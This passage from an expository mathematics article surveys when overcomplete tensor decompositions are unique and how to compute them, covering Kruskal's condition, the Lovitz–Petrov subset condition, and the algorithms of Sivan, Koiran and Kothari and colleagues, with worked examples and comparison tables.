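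A more recent result on defectivity does much better. Abo and colleagues quote a theorem that Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti proved in 2023, by which no partially symmetric format is defective at ranks sufficiently far from the ceiling. For a⊗b⊗b, "sufficiently far" means at most R rounded down, minus p + q − 1. Combined with Massarenti and Mella's theorem, this gives uniqueness for almost every tensor of rank up to

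⌊R⌋ − p − q.

When p = q = 100, the bound is 2,337 and the ceiling is 2,537.7. When p = q = 10, the bound is only 8, so it doesn't cover overcomplete tensors of that size. For equal sides, it first exceeds the side length at 11. The weakness at small sizes probably comes from the method, since losing p + q ranks matters less as the ceiling grows. For a particular small format, one could run the tangency test instead.

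Theorems of this type also apply outside tensor formats. *Identifiability from Moments in Independent Component Analysis Mixture Models* (2026) uses a general non-defectivity theorem for varieties with a group symmetry to study mixtures of signals. It shows that moments of order d ≥ 5 behave as the parameter count predicts when the dimension exceeds d and the number of mixture components is below an explicit bound.

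### What "almost every" leaves out

A tensor's decomposition can fail to be unique at any rank from two upwards if two of its terms share a vector. If the shared vector is a, the two terms sum to a⊗(b₁⊗c₁ + b₂⊗c₂). The bracket is a matrix of rank two, so the rotation problem applies and there are infinitely many decompositions. Such tensors have measure zero, but it is easy to imagine a system in which two components coincide along one index. Chiantini and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily small change in the terms restores uniqueness, though the decomposition is then as fragile as that of the quintic with two nearly equal directions.

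Some definitions of "generic" exclude even more. Hamaguchi and Tanigawa call a tensor generic if the entries of its components satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients. This excludes every tensor with rational components, including any that a computer stores. The definition with one fixed polynomial covers most rational components, but proofs seldom give that polynomial in a form one can evaluate. Showing that a given decomposition is unique therefore takes a different kind of condition.

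Theorems about almost every tensor can miss large tensors whose components all lie in low-dimensional subspaces, because these tensors form a measure-zero set. In suitable coordinates, however, such a tensor is a small array padded with zeros, and Chiantini and colleagues show that the uniqueness theorem for the small array carries over, with the same rank limit. For example, almost every 1,000×1,000×1,000 tensor whose components lie in 20-dimensional subspaces has a unique decomposition up to rank 137, the limit for a 20×20×20 tensor.

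The theorems also assume complex numbers, while most data are real. If uniqueness holds for almost all complex components, it also holds for almost all real ones, even when the alternative decompositions may be complex. This follows because a nonzero polynomial cannot vanish at every real point.

A random real tensor may, like Reznick's quintic, have no real decomposition as short as its complex one. For a 2×2×2 tensor with slices P and Q, the two-term decomposition comes from the eigenvectors of PQ⁻¹. This matrix is real, so its eigenvalues are either real or a conjugate pair, and each case has positive probability. In the conjugate case, the complex decomposition is still unique, but a real one needs three terms. Three terms have 12 parameters for 8 entries, so there are infinitely many real decompositions.

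In the exceptional cases, a tensor can still have a unique decomposition over the real numbers. For example, a real 4×4×4 tensor may be a sum of six real terms and have one other complex decomposition. Complex conjugation leaves the tensor and its first decomposition unchanged, so it must map the second decomposition to itself. The terms of the second decomposition are therefore either real or in conjugate pairs. If any pair occurs, the first decomposition is the only real one.

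## How can one tell that one particular overcomplete decomposition is unique?

The generic theorems don't settle whether a particular decomposition, such as 14 specific rank-one terms that sum to a 10×10×10 tensor, is one of the rare exceptions. Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2016), in *Effective criteria for specific identifiability of tensors and forms*, illustrate the problem with a deliberately naive test that counts the terms and returns "unique" if there are fewer than the ceiling. On randomly drawn components, this test is correct with probability one. But it also returns "unique" for a⊗a⊗a + b⊗b⊗a, where the rotation problem applies because the two terms share a vector.

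A useful test therefore has to depend on the components themselves. Chiantini and colleagues also want it to be *effective*, meaning that it succeeds for almost all components of the given size and rank. A correct test without this property could never apply. Even an effective test is usually inconclusive when it fails, since the decomposition may still be unique.

### Kruskal's condition

Joseph Kruskal published the best-known test in 1977. The *Kruskal rank* of a list of vectors is the largest k such that every k of them are linearly independent. It can be much smaller than the ordinary rank, since two parallel vectors bring it down to one however many dimensions the others span. Write k_a, k_b and k_c for the Kruskal ranks of the vectors aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ in an r-term decomposition. Kruskal's theorem states that if

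k_a + k_b + k_c ≥ 2r + 2,

then the tensor has rank r and the decomposition is unique.

In n dimensions a Kruskal rank is at most n, so Kruskal's condition requires 3n ≥ 2r + 2, or r ≤ 3n/2 − 1. For almost all overcomplete components, all three Kruskal ranks equal n, so the condition works up to this rank. The limit is lower for tensors with few slices. For an n×n×4 tensor, the Kruskal ranks add up to at most 2n + 4, which gives r ≤ n + 1. *An Efficient Uniqueness Theorem for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition* (Koiran, 2024) gives a checkable condition on the slices that works up to rank 4n/3 for this format.

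An example that one can check by hand is

x₁³ + x₂³ + x₃³ + x₄³ + (x₁+x₂+x₃+x₄)³.

Any four of the five component vectors are linearly independent, so all three Kruskal ranks are 4. Their sum is 12, the minimum that Kruskal's theorem requires for five terms (2·5 + 2). These five cubes are therefore the only way to write the tensor as a sum of five rank-one terms, even if non-symmetric terms are allowed.

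For sums of cubes in three to six variables, Kruskal's condition covers every rank at which almost all decompositions are unique. With seven or more variables, it covers only some of these ranks.

| Variables | Highest rank Kruskal's condition can certify | Highest rank at which almost every sum of cubes is unique |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 9 | 11 |
| 10 | 14 | 21 |
| 100 | 149 | 1,716 |

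The inequality cannot be weakened. Removing one variable from the example gives x₁³ + x₂³ + x₃³ + (x₁+x₂+x₃)³. The Kruskal ranks now add up to 9, one less than required, and uniqueness fails because four cubes in three variables have 12 parameters but only 10 coefficients to match. Harm Derksen showed in 2013 that such failures occur at all sizes by constructing 2r rank-one tensors that add up to zero and whose Kruskal ranks sum to 2r + 1. Moving half of them to the other side of the equation gives two different decompositions of the same tensor.

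The rank is still certain one term short of the threshold. Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026) prove in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* that if the Kruskal ranks add up to at least 2r + 1, no tensors with fewer than r terms come arbitrarily close to T. This rules out limits like the quintic 5x⁴y.

Verifying Kruskal's condition is NP-hard, a result that goes back to Leonid Khachiyan's 1995 work. The Kruskal rank is one less than the size of the smallest linearly dependent subset of the vectors, and finding that subset can require searching an enormous number of candidates. For 149 vectors in 100 dimensions, there are about 10⁴⁰ subsets of size 100.

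### A condition on every subset

Kruskal's condition can also fail for a bad reason. Add six more cubes in six new variables to the five-cube example:

x₁³ + … + x₁₀³ + (x₁+x₂+x₃+x₄)³.

The new cubes are unrelated to the old ones, so one would expect the decomposition to remain unique, but Kruskal's condition no longer holds. The same five vectors are still dependent, so the three Kruskal ranks are still 4 each and sum to 12, while the required sum has risen from 12 to 24.

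Lovitz and Petrov (2021), in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, avoid this by comparing each subset of terms with its own size. For a set S of terms, let d_a(S), d_b(S) and d_c(S) be the ordinary ranks of its vectors along the three indices. They prove that the decomposition is unique if

d_a(S) + d_b(S) + d_c(S) ≥ 2|S| + 2

for every S with at least two terms. Kruskal's condition implies this one.

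In the example with eleven cubes, a set S of independent vectors passes because 3|S| ≥ 2|S| + 2. Every other set contains all five dependent vectors and has rank |S| − 1, so it passes if 3(|S| − 1) ≥ 2|S| + 2. This simplifies to |S| ≥ 5, which holds because the set contains those five vectors.

The same calculation works for any sum of n + 1 cubes whose vectors span n dimensions, because such a list contains exactly one minimal dependent set. The condition holds when this set has at least five members, that is, when the Kruskal rank is at least 4. Chiantini and Gesmundo (2023), in *Decompositions and Terracini loci of cubic forms of low rank*, show that when the Kruskal rank is 3 or less, the sum has infinitely many decompositions. So for these sums, the decomposition is unique exactly when the subset condition holds.

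The proof is about linear dependence among the rank-one tensors themselves. A collection of vectors *splits* if one can divide it into two groups whose spans meet only at zero. Lovitz and Petrov show that m rank-one tensors always split if m ≤ d_a + d_b + d_c − 2, where d_a, d_b and d_c are the ranks for the whole collection.

Suppose T has a rival decomposition with at most r terms. The original terms and the negatives of the rival terms add up to zero. This collection can be split into pieces that do not split further, and each piece must add up to zero on its own. Consider a piece with s original terms and at most s rival terms. If s were 2 or more, the condition on those s terms would give 2s ≤ d_a + d_b + d_c − 2, and the piece would split again. So s is 1, and the piece is one original term and one rival term that cancel. Every other piece has more rival terms than original ones. But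 there are r original terms and at most r rival terms in total, so there are no other pieces, and the two decompositions are the same.

Sivan (2026), in *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization*, points out that this condition can be checked in polynomial time, even though it involves every subset of the terms. Lovitz and Petrov had described it as essentially as hard to check as Kruskal's. For a set S of terms, let f(S) be the sum of the three ranks minus 2|S|. The condition requires f(S) ≥ 2 for every set of at least two terms. Adding a vector to a large set never raises the rank by more than adding it to a smaller set inside it, so f is *submodular*, and efficient algorithms exist for minimising such functions. To check the condition, one runs such an algorithm once for each pair of terms, over all sets that contain the pair.

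The subset condition accepts many more decompositions but does not extend the range of ranks. Applied to all r terms at once, it again requires 3n ≥ 2r + 2. For applications that allow only nonnegative components, *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (2026) gives a criterion that certifies uniqueness among nonnegative decompositions in some cases where Lovitz and Petrov's condition fails.

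### Grouping the indices of a larger tensor

For tensors with more than three indices, we can prove uniqueness at higher ranks by treating several indices as one. For example, a tensor of order five and side length 10, with terms a⊗b⊗c⊗d⊗e, becomes a 100×100×10 array if we group a with b and c with d, as we did for the quintic. Any other decomposition of the original tensor would also give another decomposition of the grouped one, so uniqueness for the grouped tensor implies uniqueness for the original.

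For almost all components with r > 100, the grouped vectors have Kruskal ranks 100, 100 and 10, so the condition is 210 ≥ 2r + 2, which holds up to r = 104. Without grouping, the order-five version of Kruskal's theorem requires the five Kruskal ranks to add up to at least 2r + 4, which holds only up to r = 23. Putting three indices in one group and one in each of the others would lower the limit to r = 18. If the terms are symmetric, a⊗a has only 55 independent entries, and the limit for the 2–2–1 grouping is r = 59.

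These numbers depend on computing the Kruskal ranks of the grouped vectors directly. The Kruskal ranks of the a's and b's alone guarantee only that the vectors a⊗b have Kruskal rank at least k_a + k_b − 1, which is 19 here and gives r ≤ 23 again. That typical components do better also needs proof, because the grouped tensors form a set of measure zero among all 100×100×10 tensors, and a statement about generic tensors of that larger format could fail for all of them. Chiantini and colleagues prove that it does not, and that the grouped test is effective wherever it can apply.

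The grouped version of Lovitz and Petrov's condition is more flexible than the grouped Kruskal condition because it allows a different grouping for each subset of terms, rather than requiring a single grouping for all of them.

### Kruskal's theorem as an algorithm

The original proof of Kruskal's theorem gives no way to find the components. Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan (2026), in *An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem*, prove it by recovering them. (They describe their proof as the first algorithmic one, though Blomenhofer and Lovitz credit an earlier one to Domanov and De Lathauwer.) The procedure depends on the number

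k = 2r + 2 − (the largest sum of two of the three Kruskal ranks),

which is never larger than the smallest Kruskal rank. Suppose that the vectors bᵢ have the smallest one.

1. *Project at random.* Replace the slices of T along the second index by k random combinations of them. This replaces each bᵢ by a vector qᵢ with k entries, and with probability one any k of the qᵢ are linearly independent.
2. *Search for slice combinations of least rank.* With weights y = (y₁, …, y_k), the combined slice is M(y) = Σ ⟨y,qᵢ⟩ aᵢcᵢᵀ. A term drops out when y is perpendicular to its qᵢ, and a nonzero y can remove at most k − 1 terms. Kruskal's condition guarantees that M(y) has its lowest rank, r − k + 1, exactly when y removes that many. The algorithm finds these y by setting minors of M(y) to zero and solving the polynomial equations.
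3. *Read the solutions as intersections.* Only the direction of y matters, so fix its last entry to 1. Then y is a point in a space of k − 1 dimensions, and each equation ⟨y,qᵢ⟩ = 0 describes a hyperplane. The solutions are the points where k − 1 of the r hyperplanes meet.
4. *Find the hyperplanes.* Each of the r hyperplanes contains more of these points than any other hyperplane does. The algorithm draws k − 1 of the points at random, passes a hyperplane through them and counts how many points lie on it. After enough draws it has found all r hyperplanes, and their normal vectors are the qᵢ.
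5. *Rebuild the components.* Choose weights that remove k − 2 of the terms. The remaining terms have linearly independent a's and linearly independent c's, so simultaneous diagonalization recovers them. Subtract them from the projected tensor, isolate the other k − 2 terms one at a time with suitable weights, and solve linear equations for the original vectors bᵢ.

The five-cube example shows steps 2 to 4 in miniature. Here k = 2·5 + 2 − 8 = 4, so no slices need to go. The combined slice is a diagonal matrix with entries y₁, …, y₄, plus y₁+y₂+y₃+y₄ times the matrix of ones. Its lowest rank is 2. It reaches this rank for exactly ten directions of y, namely the four of type (1,0,0,0) and the six of type (1,−1,0,0). The plane y₁ = 0 contains six of the ten, as do the planes y₂ = 0, y₃ = 0, y₄ = 0 and y₁+y₂+y₃+y₄ = 0. No other plane contains more than five. The normals of these five planes are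 the component vectors. (Some of the ten directions have last entry zero, which is why step 1 mixes the slices at random even when it removes none.)

The decomposition is unique because T alone determines the procedure's output. Bhargava and colleagues show that any other decomposition with r terms would have the same Kruskal ranks, so the procedure would have to return that decomposition too.

The cost grows like n^O(k), because the search has k − 1 unknowns and the number of solutions is the binomial coefficient C(r, k−1). For r = n + s terms with Kruskal ranks n,

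k = 2(n + s) + 2 − 2n = 2s + 2.

One extra component gives k = 4 and ten give k = 22, so the running time is polynomial only while the excess s stays bounded. At r = 1.1n the exponent grows with n, and at Kruskal's limit k equals n. Searching for special slice combinations probably cannot be made much faster in general. Blomenhofer and Lovitz show that even computing the dimension of the set of low-rank combinations is NP-hard for tensors that satisfy Kruskal's condition.

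### A polynomial-time method

Sivan found a method that avoids this search and runs in polynomial time whenever Lovitz and Petrov's condition holds, and therefore whenever Kruskal's does. This answers a question that four computer scientists posed in 2014 with a $100 prize. For tensors of order three, the method resembles simultaneous diagonalization but uses all three indices at once.

Draw three random vectors p₁, p₂ and p₃, one for each index. Write T(pⱼ) for the n×n matrix that results from combining the slices along index j with the entries of pⱼ as weights. Put the three matrices into one 3n×3n matrix:

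```
Ω(p) =     0       T(p₃)    −T(p₂)
        −T(p₃)ᵀ      0       T(p₁)
         T(p₂)ᵀ   −T(p₁)ᵀ      0
```

Each term of T contributes a matrix of rank two to Ω(p), and the subset condition guarantees that these contributions are independent, so Ω(p) has rank 2r. We then draw a second triple q at random from the kernel of Ω(p) and form Ω(q). For each term, ⟨q₁,aᵢ⟩ = ρᵢ⟨p₁,aᵢ⟩ for some factor ρᵢ, and the same ρᵢ applies to the corresponding products with bᵢ and cᵢ. Ω(q) is therefore the sum of the same r contributions, each multiplied by its own ρᵢ. An eigenvalue computation on the two matrices separates the contributions. Each one contains multiples of aᵢbᵢᵀ and aᵢcᵢᵀ, from which we can read off the vectors.

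This construction also explains Kruskal's limit. The kernel of Ω(p) has dimension 3n − 2r and always contains p. It contains a triple that is not a multiple of p only when 3n − 2r ≥ 2, that is, when r ≤ 3n/2 − 1.

With this algorithm, one can compute a decomposition from a tensor alone and prove it unique by checking the subset condition, all in polynomial time. The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. For noisy tensors, Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan prove a robust form of Kruskal's theorem in *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability*. They replace linear independence with a lower bound on the smallest singular value of every set of k vectors. Any other decomposition with bounded vectors that reproduces the tensor up to a small enough error must then have nearly the same components, and the error in the components is at most a polynomial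 factor larger than the error in the tensor. This condition would flag the quintic with two nearly equal directions, because its singular value bound is tiny.

### Certificates at higher ranks

Some decomposition algorithms for order-three tensors certify that their output is unique beyond Kruskal's limit, up to nearly 2n components. But most of the range in which almost every decomposition is unique requires other tests.

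At higher orders, flattenings can prove uniqueness for more components than grouping can. *Effective identifiability criteria for tensors and polynomials* (2017) uses them as follows. Let f be a sum of r sixth powers in ten variables. Every third-order partial derivative of f is a combination of the r cubes ⟨aᵢ,x⟩³. If the derivatives span a space of dimension r, this space is the span of the r cubes, and the cubes of any other decomposition with r terms must span it too. So if the space contains no cubes of linear forms except the original ones and their multiples, the decomposition is unique. This works for almost all choices of components when r + 9 is less than 220, the dimension of the space of cubics, so it works up to r = 210. The grouped Kruskal condition covers r up to 81 for the same polynomials. However, finding every cube in a 210-dimensional space means solving a large system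 of polynomial equations. At order three, the method does not help with overcomplete decompositions, because a flattening with one index on one side and two on the other has rank at most n.

The tangent-space test from the previous section applies at order three, and Chiantini and colleagues adapted it to a given decomposition by replacing the random terms with the given ones. In the adapted test, the final rank condition, which excludes a curve of rank-one tensors touching the span H of the tangent spaces, must hold at each of the r terms, not only at the first. The test also requires knowing beforehand that T is a nonsingular point of the secant variety.

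The second requirement is necessary because Terracini's lemma holds only for almost every sum. At a nonsingular point, the tangent space of the secant variety has the same dimension as the variety. If H also has this dimension, it is the whole tangent space, and the tangent spaces at the terms of any other decomposition must lie inside it. At a singular point, the tangent space can be larger than H, so the test could miss another decomposition. Chiantini and colleagues give sufficient conditions for nonsingularity only when the rank is small, which limits what the test can prove about a specific tensor.

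Part of the test is useful even without that knowledge. If the tangent spaces at the given terms are independent, this decomposition does not belong to a continuous family of decompositions, although the tensor may have other decompositions. If they are dependent, the terms belong to the *Terracini locus*. As Chiantini and Gesmundo explain, the tensor then either has infinitely many decompositions or is a cusp of the secant variety, in which case the decomposition can still be unique.

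## Which algorithms decompose order-three tensors whose rank exceeds their side length?

Almost every 1,000×1,000×1,000 tensor that is a sum of up to about 333,000 rank-one terms has a unique decomposition. For generic components, however, no known polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to work beyond 2,000 terms. Sivan's method, which applies whenever Kruskal's condition holds, handles up to 1,499. Two other methods that handle more than 1,000 terms instead start from the fact that the slices of such a tensor do not commute.

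Until 2024, no polynomial-time algorithm was known for generic components even at rank 1.01n, where n is the side length. In 2014, Ignat Domanov and Lieven De Lathauwer published an algebraic algorithm that works under Kruskal's condition. Like the later procedure of Bhargava and colleagues, it searches for low-rank combinations of slices, and for generic components both run in polynomial time only while the number of components beyond n stays bounded. In 2022, Chen and Rademacher gave a method for symmetric tensors of rank n + ℓ. Koiran describes its running time as scaling like n^ℓ, so at n = 1,000 each additional component multiplies the running time by about a thousand.

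### Commuting extensions

Koiran found the first polynomial-time algorithm for decomposing generic order-three tensors whose rank exceeds their side length by a fixed percentage. It builds on a lower bound for tensor rank that Volker Strassen proved in 1983.

Take an n×n×p tensor with slices T₁, …, T_p, suppose that T₁ is invertible, and set Aₖ = T₁⁻¹Tₖ. Every slice has the form Tₖ = UDₖVᵀ, where the vectors uᵢ and vᵢ are the columns of U and V, and Dₖ is diagonal. If r = n, then U and V are square, and

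Aₖ = (Vᵀ)⁻¹D₁⁻¹DₖVᵀ.

All these matrices have the same eigenvectors, so they commute. If r > n, then U and V have more columns than rows, the inverse of Vᵀ no longer exists, and the matrices Aₖ usually don't commute. Strassen showed that their commutator [A₂,A₃] = A₂A₃ − A₃A₂ gives a bound on the rank:

r ≥ n + ½ rank [A₂,A₃].

The bound comes from treating the Aₖ as corners of larger matrices that do commute. A *commuting extension* of size r is a list of r×r matrices

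```
Zₖ  =   Aₖ  Bₖ
        Cₖ  Eₖ
```

that commute with one another. A typical tensor of rank r always supplies one. After rescaling the terms and multiplying every slice by T₁⁻¹, we can assume that UVᵀ is the n×n identity. We can then add r − n rows to U and r − n columns to Vᵀ so that the two square matrices that result are inverse to each other. Call them U′ and V′ᵀ. The matrices Zₖ = U′DₖV′ᵀ have common eigenvectors, so they commute, and their top left corners are the Aₖ.

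Now compare the top left corners of ZₖZₗ and ZₗZₖ. They are equal, which means that

[Aₖ,Aₗ] = BₗCₖ − BₖCₗ.

Each B has only r − n columns, so the right-hand side has rank at most 2(r − n). That is Strassen's bound.

Koiran's algorithm reverses this argument to find the extension from the commutators. With s = r − n, he assumes that each commutator among A₂, A₃ and A₄ has the largest possible rank, 2s, and that the column spaces of any two commutators together span 3s dimensions. By the formula above, the column space of [A₂,A₃] lies in the span of the columns of B₂ and B₃, and that of [A₂,A₄] lies in the span of the columns of B₂ and B₄. These two column spaces therefore overlap in 2s + 2s − 3s = s dimensions, and the overlap is the column space of B₂. The same comparison gives B₃ and B₄ up to a choice of basis. Koiran proves that the whole extension is unique up to a change of coordinates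 in the added dimensions, which does not affect the components of T.

The algorithm has four steps.

1. Compute the matrices Aₖ = T₁⁻¹Tₖ.
2. Compute a commuting extension of size r.
3. Stack the identity and the matrices Zₖ into an r×r×p tensor. This tensor has r components in r dimensions, so simultaneous diagonalization can decompose it.
4. Keep the first n entries of each vector along the first two indices. Multiply the vectors along the first index by T₁ to undo step 1.

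A 3×3×4 tensor of rank four shows how this works. Let T₁ be the identity, and let the other slices be

```
T₂ =  0 1 0      T₃ =  0 0 1      T₄ =  0 0 0
      1 0 0            0 0 0            0 0 1
      0 0 0            1 0 0            0 1 0
```

The product T₂T₃ has a single 1 in row 2, column 3, while T₃T₂ has it in row 3, column 2. The commutator has rank two, so the tensor has rank at least four. Its column space consists of the vectors whose first entry is zero. For [T₂,T₄] it is the second entry that is zero, so the two column spaces share only the multiples of (0,0,1), which is therefore the extra column B₂. In the same way, B₃ is (0,1,0) and B₄ is (1,0,0). Commutation then determines the remaining entries up to an irrelevant scale, and the extensions turn out to be permutation matrices. Z₂ swaps coordinates 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, Z₃ swaps 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, and Z₄ swaps 1 with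 4 and 2 with 3. Their common eigenvectors are

(1,1,1,1), (1,−1,1,−1), (1,1,−1,−1) and (1,−1,−1,1).

Dropping the last entry of each eigenvector gives four directions in three dimensions. The tensor is a quarter of the sum of the four terms u⊗u⊗w, where w is an eigenvector and u is w without its last entry.

This example is at the limit of the method. The column spaces of two commutators must together span 3(r − n) dimensions within an n-dimensional space, so 3(r − n) ≤ n, or r ≤ 4n/3. Koiran proves that almost all components satisfy the conditions up to this rank if the tensor has at least four slices. If the components are rational, the algorithm also runs in polynomial time when measured in bit operations.

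The extension must consist of diagonalizable matrices, since otherwise step 3 fails. Without that requirement, one could always use the 2n×2n matrices whose block rows are both (Aₖ, −Aₖ). These matrices commute because the product of any two is zero, but they don't help decompose the tensor. Koiran also proves that finding the smallest diagonalizable extension is NP-hard in general, so an algorithm has to rely on conditions like his.

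Two later papers extend the theory without raising the limit of 4n/3. *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem* (Koiran and Oliveira, 2025) considers tensors in which several terms share their third vector. The individual terms are then not unique, as with a⊗a⊗a + b⊗b⊗a, but the terms that share a third vector w add up to a single product M⊗w of a matrix and a vector. Koiran and Oliveira show that these products are unique if the vectors uᵢ are linearly independent and the vectors vᵢ are too, and they give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding them. The algorithm requires r ≤ n, but they expect that using it in step 3 would let Koiran's algorithm handle more tensors. This would make no difference for generic components, because no two of their third vectors are parallel.

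In *Polynomial Bounds on Degeneration Order from Commutativity Properties of Tensor Slices*, Ganesh, Koiran and Oliveira (2026) use commuting extensions to study *border rank*, the smallest r for which a tensor is a limit of tensors of rank at most r. They show that, under some conditions on its slices, a tensor T of border rank r lies on a line T + εS where all but finitely many points have rank at most r. The rank of T is then at most 2r, because T is the average of T + εS and T − εS. They also prove a version for overcomplete tensors.

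### Koszul–Young flattenings

Kothari and colleagues get close to rank 2n by arranging the slices in a much larger matrix. The smallest interesting case uses three slices:

```
M  =   −T₂  −T₃   0
        T₁   0   −T₃
        0    T₁   T₂
```

For a single term a⊗b⊗c, the slices are Tᵢ = aᵢbcᵀ. The matrix M then consists of copies of bcᵀ with the weights

```
A(a)  =   −a₂  −a₃   0
           a₁   0   −a₃
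           0    a₁   a₂
```

and its rank equals the rank of A(a). The determinant of A(a) is −a₁a₂a₃ + a₁a₂a₃ = 0, so each term contributes rank two instead of three. This depends on the signs. If all of them were positive, the determinant would be −2a₁a₂a₃, and a typical term would have rank three.

M has 3n rows, and r terms contribute rank at most 2r. If the contributions don't overlap, the rank of M is exactly 2r, a property Kothari and colleagues call *additivity*. Halving the rank then gives r, as long as 2r ≤ 3n. With an ordinary n×n slice, each term contributes rank one, so the same approach works only up to r = n.

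M contains the same information as Strassen's commutator. If T₁ is the identity, adding T₂ times the second block row and T₃ times the third to the first leaves −[T₂,T₃] as the only nonzero block in the first row. The rank of M is therefore 2n + rank [T₂,T₃]. This rank is at most 2r, which gives Strassen's bound. Sivan's matrix Ω also has 3n rows, and each term contributes rank two to it. Her method likewise works only for ranks up to just below 3n/2.

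Kothari and colleagues extend this construction to q slices and add a second parameter p. The block rows of M correspond to the subsets S of {1, …, q} with p elements, and the block columns to the subsets U with p + 1 elements. If U consists of S and one more element i, the block in row S and column U is Tᵢ, with a minus sign if an odd number of elements of U are smaller than i. All other blocks are zero. The matrix above is the case q = 3, p = 1. J. M. Landsberg and Giorgio Ottaviani introduced these matrices, now called Koszul or Koszul–Young flattenings, to prove lower bounds on tensor rank.

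A single term contributes rank C(q−1, p) unless the first q entries of a are all zero. To see this, suppose a₁ is not zero.

- Take the rows of A(a) whose subsets do not contain 1 and the columns whose subsets do. Such a row and column have a nonzero entry in common only if the column's subset is the row's subset plus the element 1. So each of these rows and columns has exactly one nonzero entry, ±a₁. There are C(q−1, p) of them, so the rank is at least this large.
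- Every other column is a combination of the columns just chosen. If W is a subset without 1, add 1 to it and call the result Y. The columns that we get by removing one element j from Y, with weights ±aⱼ, add up to zero. Every entry of this sum is the difference of two equal products, thanks to the signs. One of these columns is W, and all the others contain 1.

For a tensor with equal sides, the best choice is q = 2p + 1, which makes M square. It then has n·C(q, p) rows, and dividing by the rank of each term gives the most that additivity could allow:

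r ≤ n·q/(p + 1) = 2n − n/(p + 1).

For q = 5 and p = 2, M has 10n rows and each term has rank six, so the limit is 5n/3. As q grows, the limit approaches 2n because each term's rank is then only slightly more than half the maximum possible rank of A(a).

This count does not prove additivity. Mădălina Persu proved in her 2018 thesis that one can detect ranks up to 3n/2 with q = 3, and she conjectured that larger matrices would approach 2n. Kothari and colleagues confirmed this. For n×n×n tensors with generic components, they prove additivity up to

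r ≤ 2n(1 − 2/q) − q.

| Slices q | p | Rows of M | Rank of each term | Limit from the size of M | Proved by this formula at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3n | 2 | 1.5n | 663 |
| 5 | 2 | 10n | 6 | 1.67n | 1,195 |
| 7 | 3 | 35n | 20 | 1.75n | 1,421 |
| 17 | 8 | 24,310n | 12,870 | 1.89n | 1,747 |

At n = 1,000, the matrix for q = 17 has about 24 million rows. The highest rank up to which the formula guarantees additivity for this n is 1,873, at q = 63, but that matrix would have about 10²¹ rows. For any fixed ε, a constant q is enough to reach rank (2 − ε)n, so the running time is polynomial in n, though exponential in 1/ε.

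If the sides are unequal, the same construction works for ranks approaching n₂ + n₃, the sum of the two longer sides, provided that the ratio of those two sides stays bounded.

### From the rank to the components

The rank of M gives only the number of terms. To find the terms themselves, Kothari and colleagues look inside its column space.

1. Compute the column space of M. By additivity, it contains every vector that is a column of A(aᵢ) combined with bᵢ, for each of the r terms.
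2. Keep only the vectors that are zero in every block whose subset is not contained in {1, …, p+1}. Each term supplies one such vector, from the column of A(aᵢ) that belongs to the subset {1, …, p+1}. After one corrects the signs, this vector is dᵢ⊗bᵢ, where dᵢ holds the first p + 1 entries of aᵢ. For generic components of low enough rank, the r vectors dᵢ⊗bᵢ span everything that remains.
3. Regard these vectors as (p+1)×n matrices. Use a separate algorithm, which finds rank-one matrices in a subspace, to extract the r matrices dᵢbᵢᵀ.
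4. Exchange the second and third indices of T and repeat. This gives the vectors cᵢ, again with some leading entries of aᵢ attached.
5. Pair each b with the c that has matching entries of a.
6. Solve T = Σ aᵢ⊗bᵢ⊗cᵢ as a system of linear equations for the vectors aᵢ.

If an n×n×p tensor has at least r slices, the first two steps are unnecessary, since the slices already span the space of the matrices aᵢbᵢᵀ. The algorithm in step 3 then works up to rank (n−1)²/4. An n×n×n tensor of rank above n has too few slices to span that space, so the method uses the large matrix M to compensate.

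The procedure also certifies its result. Kothari and colleagues list eleven conditions, all about linear independence or the ranks of explicit matrices, which together guarantee that the decomposition is unique and that the algorithm finds it. This was the first uniqueness theorem to go beyond Kruskal's limit for individual order-three tensors of this shape. For n×n×n tensors, they prove that almost all components satisfy the conditions if q is at least 18 and

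r ≤ 2n(1 − 4/q) − q³/4.

The last term makes this guarantee much weaker than the one for rank detection. At n = 1,000, it covers ranks only up to 97, while simultaneous diagonalization already handles rank 1,000. It first covers overcomplete tensors at n = 2,627. It overtakes the guarantee for Sivan's algorithm only at around n = 19,400, where M would have almost seven billion rows, so Sivan's algorithm has the better guarantee at practical sizes.

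| Method | Highest rank for generic n×n×n tensors | At n = 1,000 | At n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous diagonalization | n | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Koiran | 4n/3 | 1,333 | 133,333 |
| Sivan | 3n/2 − 1 | 1,499 | 149,999 |
| Kothari and colleagues | 2n(1 − 4/q) − q³/4, for the best q | 97 | 166,808 |

The algorithm of Kothari and colleagues may well succeed at much smaller sizes than the proof covers. One could check this by testing the eleven conditions on a single random example in exact arithmetic. As with the tangency test, one success would prove the result for almost all components of the same size and rank.

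Kothari and colleagues leave open whether their guarantee extends to symmetric tensors. Sivan's guarantee covers symmetric tensors because almost all symmetric components satisfy Kruskal's condition up to the same rank.

None of the three overcomplete methods in the table comes with a proof that it tolerates noise. Each depends on exact ranks or exact intersections of subspaces, and measurement error destroys both. A noisy version of M almost always has full rank, so its column space is the whole space and contains no information. An implementation would have to treat small singular values as zero, and a robustness proof would have to show that the gap between small and large ones is wide enough. Kothari and colleagues left this analysis to future work, noting that it would also require a robust version of the algorithm in step 3. Nobody appears to have published such a proof since. The results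 show what one can compute from an exact tensor, such as one built from known weights, but offer little guidance for a tensor estimated from samples.

### The three-slice problem

Tensors with three slices are the simplest unsolved case. No efficient algorithm is known for n×n×3 tensors with generic components, even at rank 1.01n. With two slices, simultaneous diagonalization is enough, because almost every n×n×2 tensor has rank n over the complex numbers. With four slices, Koiran's algorithm works up to rank 4n/3.

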